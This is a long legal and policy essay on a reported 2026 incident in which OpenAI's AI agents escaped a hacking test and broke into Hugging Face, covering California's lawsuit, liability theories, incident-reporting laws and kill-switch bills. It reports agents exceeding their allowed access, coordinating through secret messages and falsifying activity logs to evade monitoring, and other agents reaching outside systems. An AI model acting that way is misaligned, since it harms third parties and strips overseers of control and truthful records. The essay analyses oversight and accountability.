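In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, AI agents running on those models left their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, whereas a commander who launches an autonomous weapon means it to attack something, even if she does not choose the target. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and much of the case depends on whether the company should have expected what the agents did.

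### What happened in July

OpenAI (2026) published its account on 21 July. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research prototype that the company never planned to release. OpenAI had left off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. It believes that the agents were looking for the answers to the test and that they guessed Hugging Face might have them.

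The agents took roughly 17,000 actions in under two days, according to *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). The damage was limited. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed connected with such tests, according to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it and reported it to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. It blamed a configuration error that left some test environments connected to the internet. Meta also said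 its AI systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

### What California alleges

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and leaves room for up to 100 others whom the state may identify later. California is suing under general laws on business conduct and public nuisance. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury.

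The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably, removed their safeguards for testing, and assured the public that it kept these tests under strict control and constant oversight. It says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment and were using other people's systems. On another occasion, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

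The most quoted allegation is that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that this figure counts cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but in one of them, according to the state, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June.

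OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denies obstructing the investigation and says it has found no other incident as severe. The case is still at the allegation stage, and no court has ruled on either claim.

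### What the state has to prove

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state can win by proving any one of these.

To show that a practice was unlawful, the state has to prove that OpenAI broke some other law, including any intent required if that law is a computer-crime statute. To show that a practice was unfair, the state will probably have to persuade the court that its harm outweighed its usefulness, though California's courts have not settled on a single test. OpenAI can reply that society needs to know what these models can do, and that a test with the safeguards on would not have revealed it.

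A practice is fraudulent in this sense if it is likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to show that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, or that anyone believed its statements and lost money. This may be the easiest part of the case to prove. According to NPR, OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. If it had earlier promised constant oversight, the state can use the admission as evidence that the promise was misleading. Courts tend to excuse vague assurances, such as a company's statement that it takes safety seriously, so the outcome will depend on how specific OpenAI's promises were.

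To prove a public nuisance, the state has to establish four things:

1. OpenAI's conduct interfered with something the public has a right to, and affected a considerable number of people.
2. The interference was substantial, and its harm outweighed the social value of the conduct.
3. OpenAI created the danger, or helped to create it, knowing of the hazard.
4. Its conduct was a substantial cause of the interference.

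The first will be hard to prove from the July attack alone, because the main victim was one private company. California therefore relies on the risk to everyone who uses a connected computer, and on the other incidents. Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company had no control over its drugs after selling them. That reasoning would not help OpenAI much, since it was running the agents itself.

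The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation.

| One violation is | Number | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| One action by an agent in the July attack | 17,000 | $85 million |
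| A person who read a misleading promise (invented number) | 1 million | $5 billion |

Courts can choose a lower amount for each violation, but they have found large numbers of violations in deception cases. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court counted 241,630 violations and approved a penalty of $1,250 for each, or $302 million.

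If the court counts only the losses of control, the penalty will be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and the court's orders will matter far more. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require safeguards, including better monitoring of agents. He also expects the exchange of evidence before trial to produce a fuller account of what happened, though a settlement could prevent that.

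### Was the attack foreseeable?

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous, unpredictable models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Unpredictable models can still cause foreseeable harm, because the legal test concerns the kind of harm. OpenAI did not have to know that its agents would attack Hugging Face in July.

Unpredictability alone does little to support the state's case, though. If it made every harm foreseeable, a developer would have to foresee anything its model did, and the foreseeability test would no longer distinguish careless companies from unlucky ones. The state needs evidence that pointed to this kind of harm, in which agents leave a test and enter a third party's computers. It has some, because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and was running a hacking test with the safeguards off.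 *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post, adds that OpenAI had co-authored a paper predicting exactly this behaviour.

OpenAI's best defence is that it did foresee the danger and took a reasonable precaution against it. The test environment gave the agents no direct internet access, and they got out through a previously unknown weakness in another company's software. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, used the same word and thought it was the first time an autonomous system had done something like this. A commentary in Lawfare notes that the failure OpenAI described was neither negligence nor a misconfigured test environment.

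This defence depends on describing the accident narrowly, which weakens it. Nobody knew of that particular weakness, but every security engineer knows that software contains undiscovered weaknesses. The test was meant to show whether the models could find and use them. A company running such a test has to consider that a model may also escape the system holding it.

OpenAI has a stronger argument that its precautions were reasonable. Foreseeing a danger does not make a company negligent if it took enough care, and an environment without direct internet access is a real safeguard. In Hand's terms, the burden of taking further precautions was mostly lost time. OpenAI has since tightened its controls, which it says slows its research. California's rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using such later improvements to prove fault, but the state can still ask how much of a burden the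 same measures would have been in June.

The warning signs that OpenAI allegedly missed may decide whether it should have expected the July attack. If the company knew that agents had escaped in the preceding weeks and kept using the same environment, its claim that nobody could have expected the attack would fail. If it learned of the earlier escapes only after the attack, the question is whether proper monitoring would have revealed them. The parties already seem to disagree about monitoring. OpenAI wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, but California alleges that OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face, days later.

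For the same reason, the dates of the 80 losses of control matter more than their number. Those that happened before the attack, and that OpenAI knew or should have known about, help show that the attack was foreseeable. Later ones cannot show this, but they support the state's request for a court order because they suggest that the danger continues.

OpenAI's point that every major developer has the same problem can also be used against it. A problem that common seems foreseeable, and *The T.J. Hooper* showed that a whole industry can be careless. But Anthropic reviewed its tests only after OpenAI's disclosure, so its discoveries are weak evidence of what OpenAI should have known beforehand.

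OpenAI may not be able to defend itself by arguing that the agents caused the harm autonomously. AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars that defence for defendants that developed, modified or used the AI system. The law leaves other defences open, including that the harm was unforeseeable, that the defendant did not cause it, or that someone else shares the fault. OpenAI could also argue that the law does not apply when the state sues over an attack on someone else, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff".

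AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't solve the harder part of the responsibility gap. A victim who has to prove negligence still loses if a court finds that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

### Hugging Face's own options

California does not represent Hugging Face, which could bring its own negligence suit against OpenAI. Hugging Face would have to prove carelessness and show that negligence law covers its kind of loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence because they had suffered no personal injury or property damage. Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly the cost of investigating and repairing its systems. It could argue that the agents damaged its property, but a company that had only lost customers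 would struggle to recover.

In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan proposes changing the law for cases like this. Under the proposal, a developer would owe a duty of care to anyone its AI model harms economically or emotionally by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would. If the model did something close to a crime, a jury could also infer without further evidence that the developer was careless. A break-in at another company is a clear example. The proposal would help Hugging Face because the duty would cover economic loss, and because the jury could infer carelessness even though most of the evidence is inside OpenAI.

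Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* goes further and argues for strict liability, as with blasting. Whether an escape was foreseeable would then matter much less. But a court would first have to accept that testing an AI model is as inherently dangerous as using explosives, which is not obvious given the modest damage in July.

Hugging Face may not want to sue. Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and the two companies have worked together on the investigation. OpenAI has also given Hugging Face special access to its models for cyber defence. If Hugging Face does not sue, only a public authority is likely to, even though the risk extends to people who had no part in the companies' arrangement.

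### A break-in without a burglar

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to steal test answers, prosecutors could have charged the employee under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Schneier, a security expert, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped.

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had planned and crashed machines across the country. He had not meant to damage them, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) an appeals court upheld his conviction, because the law required only that he intended to enter the computers. He received probation, community service and a fine.

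Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says it tried to keep its agents contained. That difference is probably decisive for the main offences. Cohen and colleagues point to a clause that applies when someone "recklessly causes damage", and argue that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside could count as reckless. But the same clause requires that the person "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so recklessness about the access is not enough. They also cite a lawsuit over a Porsche software update that had unintended effects, but Porsche had meant to send the update to the cars.

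Prosecutors would therefore have to attribute the agents' apparent intention to OpenAI, and no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system breaks into a computer system. The nearest ruling came on 4 August 2026 from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and concerned a Perplexity AI agent that visits Amazon's website to shop for its users. The court held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

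On that reasoning, whoever gives an agent its task is the one who accesses the computer. OpenAI was both the developer and the user in July, so it could not attribute the access to a customer. But Perplexity's users had sent its agent to Amazon, while nobody had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face. The ruling therefore helps identify who accessed the computers but leaves open whether they did so intentionally.

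The statute also lets victims sue for their losses, but they face the same difficulty because they have to prove a violation. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize computer crimes that people commit with AI. The order may change how many cases prosecutors bring, but they will still have to prove what the statute requires.

### The federal consumer investigation

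The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, does not have to prove intent to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice can be unfair even if it is only likely to cause substantial harm, provided that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm and the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The commission can therefore consider the risk that unsafe tests create as well as the damage in July.

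Myrow reports that the FTC opened an industry-wide investigation after the Hugging Face attack. The agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

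The investigation covers several companies, which addresses OpenAI's complaint about being singled out. But such investigations can take years, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. California can ask for penalties straight away, and it has jurisdiction over OpenAI's headquarters. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, so more lawsuits may follow.

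### Whose act was it?

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, objects to the phrase "went rogue" because the agents never abandoned their task. OpenAI had told them to pursue advanced hacking, reduced their refusals and relied on a barrier that failed, and the agents continued the task after getting past it. This supports California, which also dismisses talk of rogue AI. But a court still needs a method for holding a person responsible for an agent's act, and legal scholars have proposed several.

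Daniel Gervais and John Nay propose "functional intent", under which a court would treat what an agent's behaviour was directed towards as the intent behind the act, without deciding whether the agent has a mind. In July, the agents took thousands of steps to get data they had no permission to take, which anyone would call intentional if a human had done it. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a "phantom agent" framework from Stanford that similarly aims to stop developers, deployers and users from escaping civil liability by pointing to a system's autonomy.

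Functional intent could fill the gap in the computer-crime statute, but a court would need a further rule to attribute the agent's intent to the company. Such a rule seems acceptable for deciding who pays for repairs. It is much harder to accept in a criminal trial, where someone could be convicted of intending a break-in that no human intended. Matthias's objection to blaming people for what they could not control would fully apply there.

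Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, looks for human choices rather than the agent's intent. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* describes five layers at which people make these choices. At each layer, a court would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility. The table applies the layers to the July attack and to the Rathbun agent, which published the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

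| Layer | July attack | Rathbun agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is rewarded for | OpenAI | Several model developers |
| Training | OpenAI | Several model developers |
| Where it runs, with what permissions and safeguards | OpenAI | The anonymous operator, using open-source software |
| Instructions | OpenAI | The operator, in a file the agent could edit |
| Monitoring and correction | OpenAI | The operator, who let it run for days |

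This case is unusually easy because OpenAI made the main decisions at every layer. The supplier whose software contained the weakness may share some of the fault, but nobody has to work out which of five companies was in charge. Hilbert's method is more useful for the Rathbun agent, where it shows that the operator made most of the important choices and the model developers made some.

Hilbert's layers help a court organise the evidence but do not determine its decision, because his question about foreseeable harm leads back to the dispute between California and OpenAI. To ease the burden of proof, he proposes that when a foreseeable kind of harm occurs, the company would have to show that it had taken adequate care. In July's case, OpenAI would have to produce its monitoring records, and California would not have to extract them.

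Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard draw on medieval English law on animals to classify AI systems. They sort systems by how dangerous they are and whether an accountable person controls them, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* They call a harmless system with an owner, such as a city's advice chatbot, a Pomeranian. A dangerous one with an owner, such as software that drives a car, is a pit bull and needs closer regulation. Systems without an accountable owner are foxes if they do little harm and wolves if they are dangerous. Weinstock told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that a wolf's victim has no one to sue, while a Pomeranian's victim knows to sue its owner.

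Harvard Magazine presents the July attack as one version of the wolf scenario. An escaped pit bull seems a better comparison, because the agents belonged to a rich, identifiable company. For the five days before OpenAI came forward, however, Hugging Face did not know who owned them. Weinstock suggests digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions. These would have helped Hugging Face identify the owner, provided that the agents had not removed them. For dangerous agents that nobody can trace to a human, he suggests legal liability like a corporation's, which raises the same problems as electronic persons.

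The law on dogs also treats foreseeability in two ways. Under the old common-law rule, an owner was liable only if he knew his dog was dangerous, which usually meant it had already bitten someone. Under that rule, the escapes before July would be crucial. California abandoned this rule for dog bites long ago and holds owners liable even for the first bite. A legislature could likewise make developers liable the first time their AI agents break into other people's systems. Developers could hardly call this unfair, since they decide whether to run the test and can insure against some of the cost.

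### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Even a rule that made OpenAI pay for all the damage done in July would not account for the risk it took. The attack did little harm compared with what the same agents might have done in a hospital or a power grid. A loss on that scale could have left even OpenAI unable to pay the damages, and if enough people had died, there might have been no working court to hear the case.

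The law professor Gabriel Weil addresses this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes that when a small accident reveals a risk of one too large to compensate, the court should add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. Written as a formula, the idea is

award = e × (q × L) / p

Here p is the chance of the small accident, q is the chance of the catastrophe and L is the loss the catastrophe would cause. The formula divides by p because the company pays only when a small accident happens. The factor e measures how closely the two risks are linked. It equals 1 if a precaution that cuts the risk of a small accident by 10% also cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10%, and 0.5 if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by only 5%.

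Take some invented numbers. A developer's tests have a 2% chance each year of causing a break-in that costs the victim $2 million. They also have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $100 million a year. If e is 1, the award after a break-in is

$100 million / 0.02 = $5 billion

Suppose a safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve both risks. If the developer pays only compensation, the safeguard saves it $20,000 a year on average, so the developer won't install it. With Weil's award, the safeguard reduces the developer's expected payments by another $50 million a year, so the developer will install it. The public's expected losses also fall by $50 million a year, so the developer's interest now matches the public's.

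The probability q is hard to estimate. If experts' estimates range from one in a million to one in 10,000, the award could be anything from $500 million to $50 billion. Hand's P is also unknown, but the problem is worse for q because there have been no catastrophes from which to estimate it. Weil's defenders can reply that leaving the risk out treats q as zero, the only estimate that is certainly too low. That is a good reason to add something to the award, but a jury would still not know how much to add.

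American constitutional law is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable, and in the example they are 2,500 times the compensation. The court also ruled in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and most of the potential victims of a catastrophe would be outside it. California normally requires malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages, whereas Weil wants them to be available without malice or recklessness. Legislatures could change state rules but not constitutional ones. A tax or regulatory fee based on the same calculation might be easier to defend.

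Large awards would also give companies a reason to hide small accidents. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered learned of it only when Anthropic told them. A company facing $5 billion for each such discovery might choose not to review its old tests. The formula could account for undetected accidents by defining p as the chance of an accident that someone detects, but this would increase both the award and the temptation to hide accidents. Weil's proposal would therefore work best alongside a duty to report accidents, with penalties for concealment that exceed the award.

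## Laws on reporting loss of control and shutting AI down

California already requires AI developers to report their worst accidents, but state officials decided that this duty did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face. The public learned of the attack only because the two companies announced it. California's governor, members of Congress and OpenAI have since proposed stricter rules. Some proposals would require developers to report more. Others would require them to keep a way to shut their systems down, and would let officials order a shutdown.

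### What California counts as a critical incident

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law's central term is "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also do one of the following:

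- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

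| Critical safety incident | The July attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their theft or alteration, causing death or injury | No death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | A cyberattack without human oversight, but nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no death or injury |
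| Deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit it | Agents faked some of their logs; the other conditions are open to argument |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". He was clearly right about the first three kinds of incident. The fourth, in which a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", is a closer case. According to Mission Local, an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. The report came out in late August, after Snow had spoken.

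KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion appears only in the definition of deception and covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI. The company has a better argument under the law's last condition, because stealing test answers does not obviously make the death of 50 people more likely. But hundreds of agents that coordinate a break-in and doctor the records could do much more harm with a different target, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

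### A law for gathering evidence

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a response to a problem much like the Collingridge dilemma. The law leaves companies to manage the risks but requires them to disclose evidence that the state can use to write better laws.

The injury requirement works against this aim. If one escape in 1,000 killed or injured someone, an average of 999 harmless escapes would occur before the law required developers to report one on that ground. Those harmless escapes would contain most of the useful evidence about how agents get out and which safeguards fail. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

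Even if SB 53 had required OpenAI to report the attack, the public might have learned little, because the law exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services has to publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in January 2027. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

When the law doesn't require an independent investigation, the company being investigated can set the terms. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation either.

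SB 53 does cover some of what happens inside a company. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain in it how they manage the risk that a model used internally will get around their oversight. OpenAI could therefore have broken the law by not following its own framework, even if it never had to report the attack. But each company writes its own framework and can dispute what it means. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it had complied and called the wording of its framework ambiguous.

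### OpenAI asks for a wider law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, meaning cases in which a model could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants the law to require stronger security throughout a model's development.

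The change would cover the July attack because it does not require an injury. It would also address escapes that a company has not noticed and so cannot report. But the definition is too narrow to cover the agents' alleged access to OpenAI's own critical systems, because no other organisation was involved.

An incident at Anthropic would probably not count either. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The model apparently bypassed no security controls, but it was submitting real applications while its developer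 thought it was using a practice form.

After Anthropic disclosed this in October, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. Congress has not passed a law requiring this, and the practices that federal agencies published a few days later are voluntary. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies still decide what, when and how to report.

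In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says OpenAI's proposal could create a "moat" by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford, though he adds that the protections may be necessary anyway. California could avoid most of this problem by applying the new duties only to companies above the existing $500 million threshold. But a start-up that trains a model capable of breaking into other companies would then be exempt, even though the danger to the victim is the same.

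### New York and Illinois

New York has passed the RAISE Act and Illinois has passed SB 315, both modelled partly on SB 53.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers |
| Yearly independent audits | No | No | From 2028 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

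According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline applies only to incidents that meet the legal definition.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can examine safeguards before anything goes wrong and could find escapes that the developer missed. But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies to get more work.

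### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Officials learn from a report what has already happened, but someone must also be able to stop the system to limit the harm. The people who run stock markets have years of experience with machines that trade too fast for humans to follow.

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, traced the loss to a software update. A technician had installed new code on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the last. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the signal that activated it. The old program was supposed to send small orders until it had filled a customer's request, but Knight had since moved the function that counted filled orders, so the program kept sending more. It made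 more than four million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

Knight had no procedure for such an emergency. Its system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. When the losses began, engineers guessed that the new code was at fault and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old program on those as well. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so stopping after five minutes would have saved roughly $400 million.

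In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million for inadequate risk controls. The fine was much smaller than Knight's loss, which almost destroyed the company and gave every other broker a strong financial reason to install better controls. AI developers have a weaker incentive to install controls when the damage falls on others, as it did on Hugging Face.

Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Firms must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, and their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds.

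A kill function can limit a loss, but some trades may go through before anyone notices the error. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London, where similar rules apply, meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, and an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Prices fell briefly across Europe, and British regulators later fined the bank £61.6 million.

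Shutting down an AI model is harder than cancelling trades. Cancelling an order rarely endangers anyone, but people could be harmed if officials stop a model that a hospital or power company relies on. Exchanges can also block a trading firm's orders before they reach the market, whereas an AI agent may have already copied itself or left programs running on other people's computers.

### A vetoed switch and a Montana policy

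In 2024, California nearly adopted a law requiring some AI developers to be able to shut down their models. The bill, SB 1047 by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut down the training, the model and any modified versions under the developer's control. The bill would also have required yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours.

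Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". Smaller models can be dangerous too, but that is a reason to extend the law to them rather than to leave the large ones without an off switch.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the July attack. He is probably right about reporting, since the bill counted a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even when nobody was hurt. It is less clear that the shutdown duty would have helped, because OpenAI was running the agents on its own systems and could presumably have stopped them once it knew what they were doing.

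Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the government's power to restrict computing. It also requires anyone who lets AI control critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of recognised standards, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which recommend a way to disengage or deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. Operators must therefore consider a shutdown mechanism but are not clearly required to install one, although some accounts describe the act as a shutdown law.

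### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the July attack, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a shutdown bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or similar channel and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

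These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down completely. They would have 15 days to report any of the following to the Department of Homeland Security:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
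- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, which the bill defines as the pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended.

Unlike SB 53, the bill does not require any harm, so it would cover many events that SB 53 leaves out. Perhaps some of these would be trivial, because a customer service agent that strays from its task is also pursuing an unintended goal.

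If one of these incidents occurred, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve its records and the model's weights, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed the order, which officials would then verify.

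A company that failed to maintain the required controls could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company that just meets the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day from the system, so obeying the order would cost it much less than the maximum fine. One that earns $50 billion a year from its model takes in about $137 million a day, so paying the fine could cost it less than shutting down. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and this would probably matter more than the fine to a company of that size.

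The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". It might therefore not cover the July attack, which helped to inspire the bill but began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists this among the open questions. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and that the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still under way. Congress could solve the problem by ending the exclusion as soon as a system reaches outside the test.

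### Would a switch work?

The strongest practical objection to shutdown laws is that anyone can download the weights of an open model, and the developer can't stop copies running on other people's computers. Wiener, who wrote California's shutdown bill, says the "genie is out of the bottle". H.R. 9917 avoids the problem by covering companies that sell access to a system, and it directs officials who update its definitions to consider how developers release weights. This approach leaves open models largely uncovered, but it still gives the government a way to stop the hosted systems most businesses rely on, and it may lead some developers to keep their most dangerous models closed.

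For those businesses, a shutdown could itself cause serious harm. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

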